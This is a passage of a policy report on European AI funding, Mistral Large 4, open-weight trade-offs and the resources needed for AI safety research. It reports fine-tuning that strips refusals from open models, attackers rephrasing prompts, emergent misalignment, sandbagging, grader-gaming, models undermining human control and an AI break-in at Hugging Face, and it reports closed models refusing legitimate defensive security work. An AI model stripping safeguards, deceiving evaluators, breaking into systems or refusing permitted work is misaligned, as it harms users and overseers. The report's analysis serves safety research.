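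Much of the extra European money would also go to American chip companies. If Europe bought several years' worth of accelerators at once, it would pay high prices for machines that soon become outdated.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 strengthened the case for caution. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. European governments would now share these worries if they had matched American investment during the boom.

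A fall in share prices does not show that the technology has stopped improving or that the data centres are useless. It could help European buyers if American companies ordered fewer chips and chip prices fell. But it could also make the gigafactories harder to fund, because they need at least €20 billion from private investors, who may now want better terms or stay away.

Spending $200 billion a year would be extravagant, because Europe might still be unable to build a frontier model. Europe can get more from smaller sums by paying for enough computers to run a fallback model and enough skilled people to test it. The strongest argument for spending more is that cheap models are poor substitutes where Europe most needs the best ones. Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and most national models are much weaker still.

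### What the next EU budget would pay for

The EU is negotiating its budget for 2028–2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion, including a new European Competitiveness Fund that would merge 14 existing programmes. One part of the fund, Digital Leadership, is the main source of EU money for AI infrastructure. Open Future notes that the Technological Sovereignty Package relies on it as the "centrepiece" of its investment plans. Horizon Europe would continue to pay for research.

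Every proposal since then has been smaller.

| Date | Proposal | Whole budget, compared with the Commission's plan | Money for competitiveness, compared with the Commission's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Cyprus, then chairing the Council | About 2% less | About 4% less for the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe |
| October 2026 | Ireland, the current chair | 8% less | 12.8% less |
| November 2026 | António Costa, president of the European Council | 10% less | About 16% less for competitiveness, prosperity and security |

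The Cypriot proposal is the most recent one with a detailed breakdown. It would give Digital Leadership €52.6 billion and Horizon Europe €167.9 billion, compared with the Commission's €54.8 billion and €175 billion, according to Science|Business' *Council budget proposal for the Framework Programme*. The negotiating text from the Council of the EU (2026) has lower figures, €43.6 billion and €148.6 billion, mainly because it uses 2025 prices, while Science|Business includes expected inflation. The Council text also puts €9.7 billion of the Competitiveness Fund into a separate line for general objectives.

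Neither breakdown lists AI separately, and Digital Leadership also has to fund chips, cloud services and other digital technology. If it took the same 16% cut as the rest of its budget heading under Costa's plan, it would have about €46 billion, or €6.6 billion a year. The second phase of the gigafactories could take up to €4 billion of the total. Amazon forecasts that its capital spending in 2026 will be more than 25 times the €6.6 billion yearly amount.

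The fund could attract more money through guarantees, under which the EU covers part of the loss if a project fails. The Council text allows up to €70 billion of guarantees across all the EU's internal policies. With a guarantee, a bank may be willing to lend to a data centre at little cost to taxpayers, but officials can also announce much more money than they spend. The text would also let the EU favour European companies when awarding money from the fund, where necessary to protect its economic interests and autonomy.

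Competitiveness funding is an easy target for cuts because no government knows in advance how much of the money its country will win. Regional aid and farm subsidies are more predictable. Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* reported that the Cypriot plan largely spared them and suited the "Friends of Cohesion", the mostly southern and eastern countries that defend regional aid. The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026) reported that the Irish plan cut competitiveness funding more deeply and that Parliament's negotiators rejected it.

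Costa's plan would spend less than the Commission wanted, but it would still raise spending on competitiveness by 120% and on Horizon Europe by 57% compared with the current budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). Parliament's negotiators rejected this plan too. They measure the budget as a share of the EU's national income, and under Costa's plan that share would fall from the 1.11% agreed in 2020 to 0.97%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026).

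Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) reported that part of the money would come from a 3% levy on large companies' digital services. American technology companies would pay much of the levy and so help finance Europe's attempt to depend on them less. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, warned of an American backlash. After the events of June, that backlash could include limits on access to AI models as well as tariffs.

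EU leaders met on 26 November to agree on the budget but ended their talks early the next morning without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted a smaller budget but more emphasis on competitiveness and defence. Macron called the proposed cuts a "strategic mistake". Southern and eastern countries refused to give up farm and regional money.

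The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. All 27 governments must agree, and Parliament must consent. Macron has said if there is no deal by the end of the year, France's presidential election will push the talks into the second half of 2027. The Commission expects to choose the gigafactory consortia in early 2027, so the winners might have to sign contracts without knowing whether the EU will have any money for the second phase.

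## Models built in Europe and how their developers handle safety

Mistral AI makes the most capable general-purpose models of any European-owned company. Universities and publicly funded projects make smaller ones. Europeans can run many of these models without depending on a foreign developer, but they still have to find out whether the models are safe.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model reads text and images and has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the network contains 128 groups of parameters, called experts. For each fragment of a word, it uses four of them plus one that always runs, or only about 49 billion parameters in all. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the machine still has to hold the whole model in memory.

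Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell accelerators in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this took about two months. If each accelerator equals 2.5 H100s and ran at 40% of its peak speed, the training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a fifth of the threshold in the Biden administration's diffusion rule. At €2 per H100-hour, it would have cost about €27 million, not counting staff, data, failed experiments and later training. EuroHPC's JUPITER is about two and a half times as powerful as Mistral's accelerators combined and could have done the same work in under a month. Europe already has enough publicly owned computing power to train a model of this class, if JUPITER's other users are willing to wait.

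The company Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on office work, coding, science and general knowledge and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. The table shows scores from October and November 2026 on version 5 of the index.

| Model | Developer's country | Could users download the weights? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
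| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet in late October | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | 26 |

Mistral's Large 4 scored less than half as high as the leading American models on the Artificial Analysis index, and below Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models. It did best on office work, with 40.6 out of 100, and worst on science, with 13.0, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the preview had scored 38 on an older version of the index. The later score is lower because Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones, not because the model got worse. Open-weight models in general fell further behind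 after the change.

Mistral's case for Large 4 rests mainly on coding and cyber defence. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming tasks done through a command line, three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score from 28% to 41%. GLM-5.3 scored 40% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, so Mistral's lead among open-weight models could last only until Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights.

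The claim to lead on FrontierCode 2.0 is weaker. This test measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran the same test on an October version of the DeepSeek model at maximum effort and got 28%, so the ranking depends on the version and settings.

*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. In Mistral's own chart, it ranks third on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index with 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56%. The Large 4 preview scored 82%, higher than any other model, on the part of the index that requires models to reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Several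 leading American models scored near zero on that part because they refused. Maier therefore thinks the result partly measures what developers allow their models to do.

Large 4 is more impressive as a fallback. Mistral offers a compressed version that stores each parameter less precisely and runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 accelerators. At $30,000–50,000 each, these would cost $120,000–200,000, less than a tenth of the price of the 64 accelerators that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3. A city government or a hospital group could afford such a machine, although it would serve far fewer people at once than the 64-accelerator system.

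### Mistral's money, owners and suppliers

Mistral raised about €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, and ASML acquired an 11% stake (Kaufmann, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, 2026). A year later it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, from investors including South Korea's Samsung, according to *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026). Both rounds are complete, and the second was three times the EU's firm commitment to all seven gigafactories.

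Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's accelerators, and several American venture capital firms also hold minority stakes in the company.

Stock told Nolan that Mistral had trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, a fraction of the power its competitors use. A large gigafactory would need at least 150 megawatts in its second phase. Mistral runs the model as an online service in Europe, under European law and without relying on other digital service providers. The service therefore offers data residency and operational control, though legal immunity depends on Mistral's business abroad.

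Mistral's licence lets anyone download, modify and use Large 4 commercially, but a company that wants to sell access to it as a service needs a separate licence. Large 4's predecessor had the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). A ministry can run Large 4 itself without permission, but OVHcloud would need Mistral's permission to run it for the ministry's smaller neighbours. Maier considers the restriction a reasonable business choice, since Mistral has to earn money from a model it gives away.

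### Aleph Alpha and the publicly funded models

Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, Germany's best-known developer, shows how hard it is to keep competing to build the largest models. In 2023 it announced funding of $500 million, but much of this was research grants and orders, not investment in shares. In 2024 it stopped trying to build the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. It has since formed a partnership with the Canadian developer Cohere, which gives it access to stronger models but makes it more dependent on a foreign company. If Cohere controlled Aleph Alpha, the Commission would have to approve Canada before Aleph Alpha could offer cloud services at assurance level 3 or above.

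Most other German AI companies do different work. Kaufmann quotes a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) who names the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and Neura Robotics among the most innovative. DFKI and the French institute Inria are setting up a joint AI centre, which was due to start work by the end of 2026.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion word fragments in more than a thousand languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia accelerators in the publicly owned Alps supercomputer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per word fragment. That gives about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations for the larger version, a third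 of the estimate for Large 4.

Apertus performs well below the frontier, but the Canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS. The canton could do this on its own machines. About two-thirds of the national models that governments have paid developers to train from scratch are smaller than Apertus, so most of them are probably suited, at best, to narrow uses like this.

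The EU's main project of this kind is OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 and is due to run for three years. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres, led by Charles University in Prague, are to build a family of open models that cover all the EU's official languages. The budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. Mistral's latest funding round was 80 times as large. The OpenEuroLLM partners can also use EuroHPC's supercomputers.

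Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including all the EU's official ones, which has weakened part of the case for the project. A government that wants a model in its own language can now adapt Large 4. CNAS finds that Mistral's models are already among the most popular starting points for national projects, after Meta's Llama. The better argument for OpenEuroLLM and Apertus is that their training data and methods are open, as well as their weights, so researchers who want to know why a model gives a dangerous answer can search the texts it was trained on.

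Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, prefers competition. It invites teams that want to found new frontier developers, funds several at first and keeps funding the most promising. This spreads the risk over several technical ideas and makes it easier to pursue an unusual one than it would be in a consortium of twenty partners. But training a frontier model costs so much that the winners would need private investors, a much cheaper method or both.

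### What developers have promised

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere have signed it, as have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a signature does not distinguish European developers from American ones.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU. The AI Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Apertus falls below this threshold. Large 4 would exceed it unless Mistral used its accelerators less than half as efficiently as the estimate above assumes. The developer of a model above the threshold must define in advance which risks it would not accept and test the model for them. It must normally also use outside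 evaluators, and report the results and any serious incidents to the AI Office.

However, the Code lets developers keep most of this from the public. They send the AI Office their framework, which explains how they identify and limit serious risks, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if publishing it helps reduce those risks. A hospital choosing between Large 4 and an American model may therefore be unable to compare how thoroughly the developers tested them.

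Mistral has been slower to publish a safety framework than some of its competitors. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025, the American evaluation group METR found twelve published frameworks, including Cohere's but not Mistral's.

The best-known independent rating of AI developers' safety practices, the AI Safety Index, did not grade Mistral, Aleph Alpha or Apertus in its December 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the index. Outside experts give each company a letter grade, as in American schools, based on what it has published and its answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or D−. Companies that publish more tend to do better in such an index, even if a secretive competitor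 tests its models just as carefully.

### How Mistral tested Large 4

Mistral let outsiders attack the model for about three weeks before it released the weights. The testers were cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities, which Mistral does not name in its announcement. They used a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber abilities. This is good practice for an open-weight model, because it gives the developer some idea of what the model could do once a criminal removed its safeguards.

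Mistral kept training the model during the same three weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench rose by nearly half, so unless the testers also received the later versions, they tested a model noticeably weaker at programming than the one Mistral released. Mistral could have avoided this by finishing the model before testing it, but that would have delayed the launch.

On safety, Mistral emphasises how often Large 4 refuses harmful requests. In Mistral's own comparison, the model refused cyber-related questions from three public tests 96.6% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its lead over Kimi K3 is small, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. If each new wording had an independent 3.4% chance of working, the attacker would have about even odds of success after 20 attempts. The refusal rate covers only cyber-related questions,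 so it does not show whether the model would deceive its users or help somebody make a biological weapon.

According to Maier, Mistral reported some misuse for cyberattacks among the requests to its online service and is adjusting the safeguards. Antipov (2026) adds in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* that the model refused attempts to attack live targets in the traffic Mistral observed. The company is restricting a version for more advanced security testing to vetted business partners, who may use it only on their own systems or with the owner's explicit consent. Anthropic limits access to its Mythos models in much the same way.

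Stock argues that companies should prefer Mistral's Large 4 because somebody could alter a Chinese model to leak their secrets. European customers can at least sue Mistral in a European court, and Mistral has a reputation in Europe to lose. But a hidden instruction is no easier to find in Large 4's weights than in those of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3. A cautious buyer would run the same tests on both models and block both from sending data outside the company.

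### The trade-off in open weights

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't control how people use them. People can remove the safeguards by briefly training the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This changes the parameters slightly, so that the model stops refusing but keeps nearly all its skills. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200. Afterwards, the model refused about 1% of harmful requests. Large 4 is 15 times as large, so doing the same to it would cost more, but a criminal group could probably still rent the machines.

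Maier points out that none of Mistral's refusal figures measures this. Mistral also cannot change the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. If someone finds a dangerous ability next year, Anthropic could block it for all its users within hours, while Mistral could protect only the users of its own service.

Mistral replies that refusals also hurt defenders, and events in July support this. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's security team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Nolan reports that the models refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. The team finished the job with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attackers often get around closed models' safeguards, so strict refusals can leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers have.

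Open weights also help safety researchers. Outsiders who use a closed model through its developer's service usually see only its answers, and the developer can end their access. With the weights, they can look inside the model, change parts of it and see how that affects its behaviour. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

Whether these benefits outweigh the danger depends largely on which models attackers can already get. Before Large 4 came out, they could download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores higher on the Cyber Index and whose sister model refuses far fewer harmful requests. The release therefore gave attackers little new, but it gave European defenders a model from a company under European law.

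That argument would fail for a European model that was clearly better than every other open model, which is what Mistral wants to build. The first open-weight model able to break into well-defended networks would give every attacker a new ability, and nobody could withdraw the model once it was released. Its developer could delay releasing the weights for some months so that defenders could first use the model to find and repair their own flaws. Mistral's three-week preview was a short version of this, but organisations often take longer than three weeks to install a repair.

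## What safety research needs: people, computing and access to models

Safety research capacity is the amount and kind of safety research that a region's people, computing, model access and money allow. These inputs are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest one usually sets the limit. Suppose a university has five researchers who can each keep 16 accelerators busy. Expanding its cluster from 8 accelerators to 80 would help them a lot, but expanding it from 80 to 800 would help very little. If they wanted to know why OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, they would need OpenAI's records, however many accelerators they had.

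### What each kind of work requires

The simplest safety research is to ask a model questions or give it tasks and study what it does. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills this way. A researcher needs only an account to test a closed model, because the developer runs it on its own machines and charges for each query.

Researchers with an ordinary account see less of a model than its developer does. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often hide the raw version. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some outside testers these raw chains of thought and others versions of a model with fewer safeguards. Reading the reasoning helped testers catch "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

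Other work requires changing the model or looking inside it. Researchers fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further, to find out how easily bad behaviour arises or safeguards fail. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service but keep the weights, which researchers need if they want to study a model's internals. Those who want to test a new training method may have to train a model from scratch, which takes much more computing but doesn't require anyone else's permission.

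| Kind of work | Typical question | Access needed | Computing for one study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour from outside | Will the model help someone attack a network? | Queries | Little or none of the researcher's own for a closed model |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Does training on one bad habit produce others? | A fine-tuning service or the weights | From a few hours on one accelerator to weeks on 16 or more |
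| Studying internals | Which internal patterns lead the model to refuse? | The weights | One accelerator for a small model, about 16 for a very large one; far more to build the tools |
| Training new models | Is a model safer if it never reads certain texts? | Training data and code | Thousands of accelerator-hours or more |
| Examining a developer's own work | Did training reward the model for deceiving its supervisors? | Internal models, records and staff | Varies; the developer usually supplies it |

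The amounts are rough, and the cost of a single kind of work can vary enormously. Tests of AI agents are expensive because an agent may work on one task for hours. The results depend partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A tester who uses a poor harness could therefore wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

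### Running a trillion-parameter model for a week

A European team that wants to study an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Mistral Large 4, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to hold the weights at one byte per parameter. That requires at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. In practice the team would use 16, because servers usually contain eight accelerators each and the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

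Running 16 accelerators for a week takes 2,688 accelerator-hours (16 × 168), which costs about €5,400 at €2 an hour. If the two servers together produced 2,000 word fragments a second, they would produce about 1.2 billion in that week. That would make more than a million answers of a thousand fragments each, enough for a large study of how the model behaves.

Mistral spent about €27 million on computing to train Large 4, according to the earlier estimate. For the same money, the team could run the model for about 5,000 weeks, or nearly 100 years.

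Fine-tuning is harder to fit on 16 accelerators. A common method trains every parameter and needs about 16 bytes of memory for each, because the machine has to store both the parameter and data on how it is changing. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 accelerators. Researchers usually avoid this by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small add-on, often less than 1% of the model's size. Training the add-on takes little more memory than running the model and is good enough for many experiments.

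Researchers cost more than machines in work of this kind. A five-person team costs €600,000 a year if each member costs €120,000 in salary and overheads, while renting 16 accelerators for the year costs about €280,000. The team would also need someone who can keep a model running across two servers, a skill that companies pay well for.

### Bad behaviour from 6,000 lessons in bad code

One of the most influential safety experiments of recent years needed very little computing. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published their discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw, and then asked the model about other subjects.

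The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models trained on secure code did not change this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. It seems to matter whether the model learns to deceive the person it is helping.

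The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o but also found a weaker effect in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. If each training example was 500 tokens (word fragments) long, fine-tuning that model took about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the run in under half an hour. Real software is less efficient, and the researchers trained many versions to check their results, but the cost of one run is still closer to the price of a restaurant meal than to the size of a research grant. Other researchers later reproduced the effect in models with half a billion parameters.

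Explaining what had happened inside GPT-4o required better access to the model. OpenAI's researchers compared its internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found that a pattern associated with toxic characters became stronger in the misaligned versions. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment. Outsiders could look for similar patterns in open-weight models, but not in GPT-4o, because they did not have its weights.

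### Tools for looking inside a model

A model turns each fragment of text into long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains one reason. A single unit in the network often becomes active in several unrelated contexts, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has units.

Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these concepts. An autoencoder takes a list of numbers *x* from inside the model and calculates a much longer list, *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*). The autoencoder learns the numbers in *M* and *b*, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A second calculation uses *c* to reconstruct *x*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises non-zero entries in *c*, so only a few entries are non-zero at once. If the method works, each entry, called a feature, corresponds to something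 a person can recognise, such as a legal phrase or an insult.

Training these tools for a whole model is expensive, so Google DeepMind released a set called Gemma Scope in 2024 for two of its smaller open-weight models. It contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announced a much larger set for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

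Endigest, an automated digest of technology news, reports that making the second set involved training tools with more than a trillion parameters in total, about as many as Large 4 has, and storing about 110 petabytes of data. At €20 per terabyte a month, storage alone would cost €2.2 million a month, which few university groups could pay.

Researchers who reuse the tools avoid nearly all of that expense. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reused Google's published autoencoders for every layer of this model to test whether the labels that AI systems write for features still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which only 10 to 20 were typically active at a time. The study repeated its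 main analyses on two smaller Gemma models and one of Meta's.

One well-funded organisation can save hundreds of small teams the costly work of building their own tools. The drawback is that everyone ends up studying the models for which tools exist. A 27-billion-parameter model is far less capable than frontier models, so research on it would miss problems that appear only in more capable ones.

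### Training a model to test a safeguard

Researchers can't answer some safety questions with a finished model. Companies usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous facts, so a little fine-tuning can undo the refusals. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, tried filtering the training data beforehand to remove texts that could help someone make a biological weapon.

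Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion word fragments, filtering the texts in different ways. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects, with little loss of ability elsewhere. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge, including fine-tuning on 300 million word fragments of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so the method offers less protection when a model can search the internet.

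Training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, by the rule of thumb used earlier for Apertus. That is almost 16,000 hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed, or about €32,000 at €2 an hour. This is a thousandth of the estimate for Large 4, but nearly six times the cost of running a trillion-parameter model for a week. The experiment also needed several models to compare.

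### How much computing academics have

Many academics could not afford such an experiment. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) describes an April 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. One professor at an American college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs.

Four H100s would be plenty to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model described above, but they would take more than five months to train one of the filtered models and could not hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The paper shows that careful engineering helps. Its researchers worked out how to train a one-billion-parameter model on four GPUs in 18 days, whereas the original developers used 64 GPUs for three days.

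The survey is old, and its respondents may not be typical because the researchers recruited them through social media and academic chat groups. It is still used because there is no better one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites it alongside Epoch AI data, which attributed nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 to industry and identified none from academia.

Shared computing clusters help, but less than their size suggests, because researchers have to wait to use them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an American workshop, found that university clusters typically had a few hundred data-centre GPUs and that researchers often spent a long time in the queue. A safety team that wants to test a new model in the week of its release can't wait two months for computing time.

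It is less clear how much research improves when scientists have more computing. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 lead authors. Papers that used more computing received more citations, but famous groups attract both, so the computing may not have caused the citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language technology conferences. Citations are also a poor measure of safety work, because a test that stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model may never appear in a journal.

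### What only the developer can provide

A model can cause harm before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluation company founded in London, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a developer supervises its models, and that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

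Outsiders therefore need access to saved copies of the model from different stages of training, the tasks that training rewarded, and records of what the model did inside the company. Developers have given them more of this access in 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an American evaluation group, use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

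In September, after the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person METR team had started work on these terms. The team has company laptops, desks, and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

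Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on removing certain kinds of information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the examples of customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much this restriction can matter. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that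 METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. A supercomputer would have added almost nothing, but the team could not have done the work without Anthropic's permission.

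### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named the four organisations it had chosen: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. The table compares METR's agreement at Anthropic with the two best-documented agreements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
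|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages it | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Not specified |
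| Limits on publication | Redactions in predefined categories | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results about unreleased models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether they try to do so in tests or in daily use at OpenAI, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice. There is some reason to worry, because Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that models could increasingly put what they thought the grader wanted ahead of the user's instructions as reward-based training went on. Researchers could not have traced that change with access to only the finished model.

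METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage that rewards a model for good results. It recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring of models, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of it. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and repair models during training, and will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme, but says it does not meet the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September.

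Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An uncensored report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Conversations among employees often reveal problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. A company has good reasons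 to protect private messages and trade secrets, but these justify vetting the assessors carefully, not necessarily keeping them out.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. An assessment of six weeks or four months at OpenAI falls well short of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. All of these agreements are voluntary, so the developer can decline to renew them unless a law gives someone the power to demand access.

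### Where the people would come from

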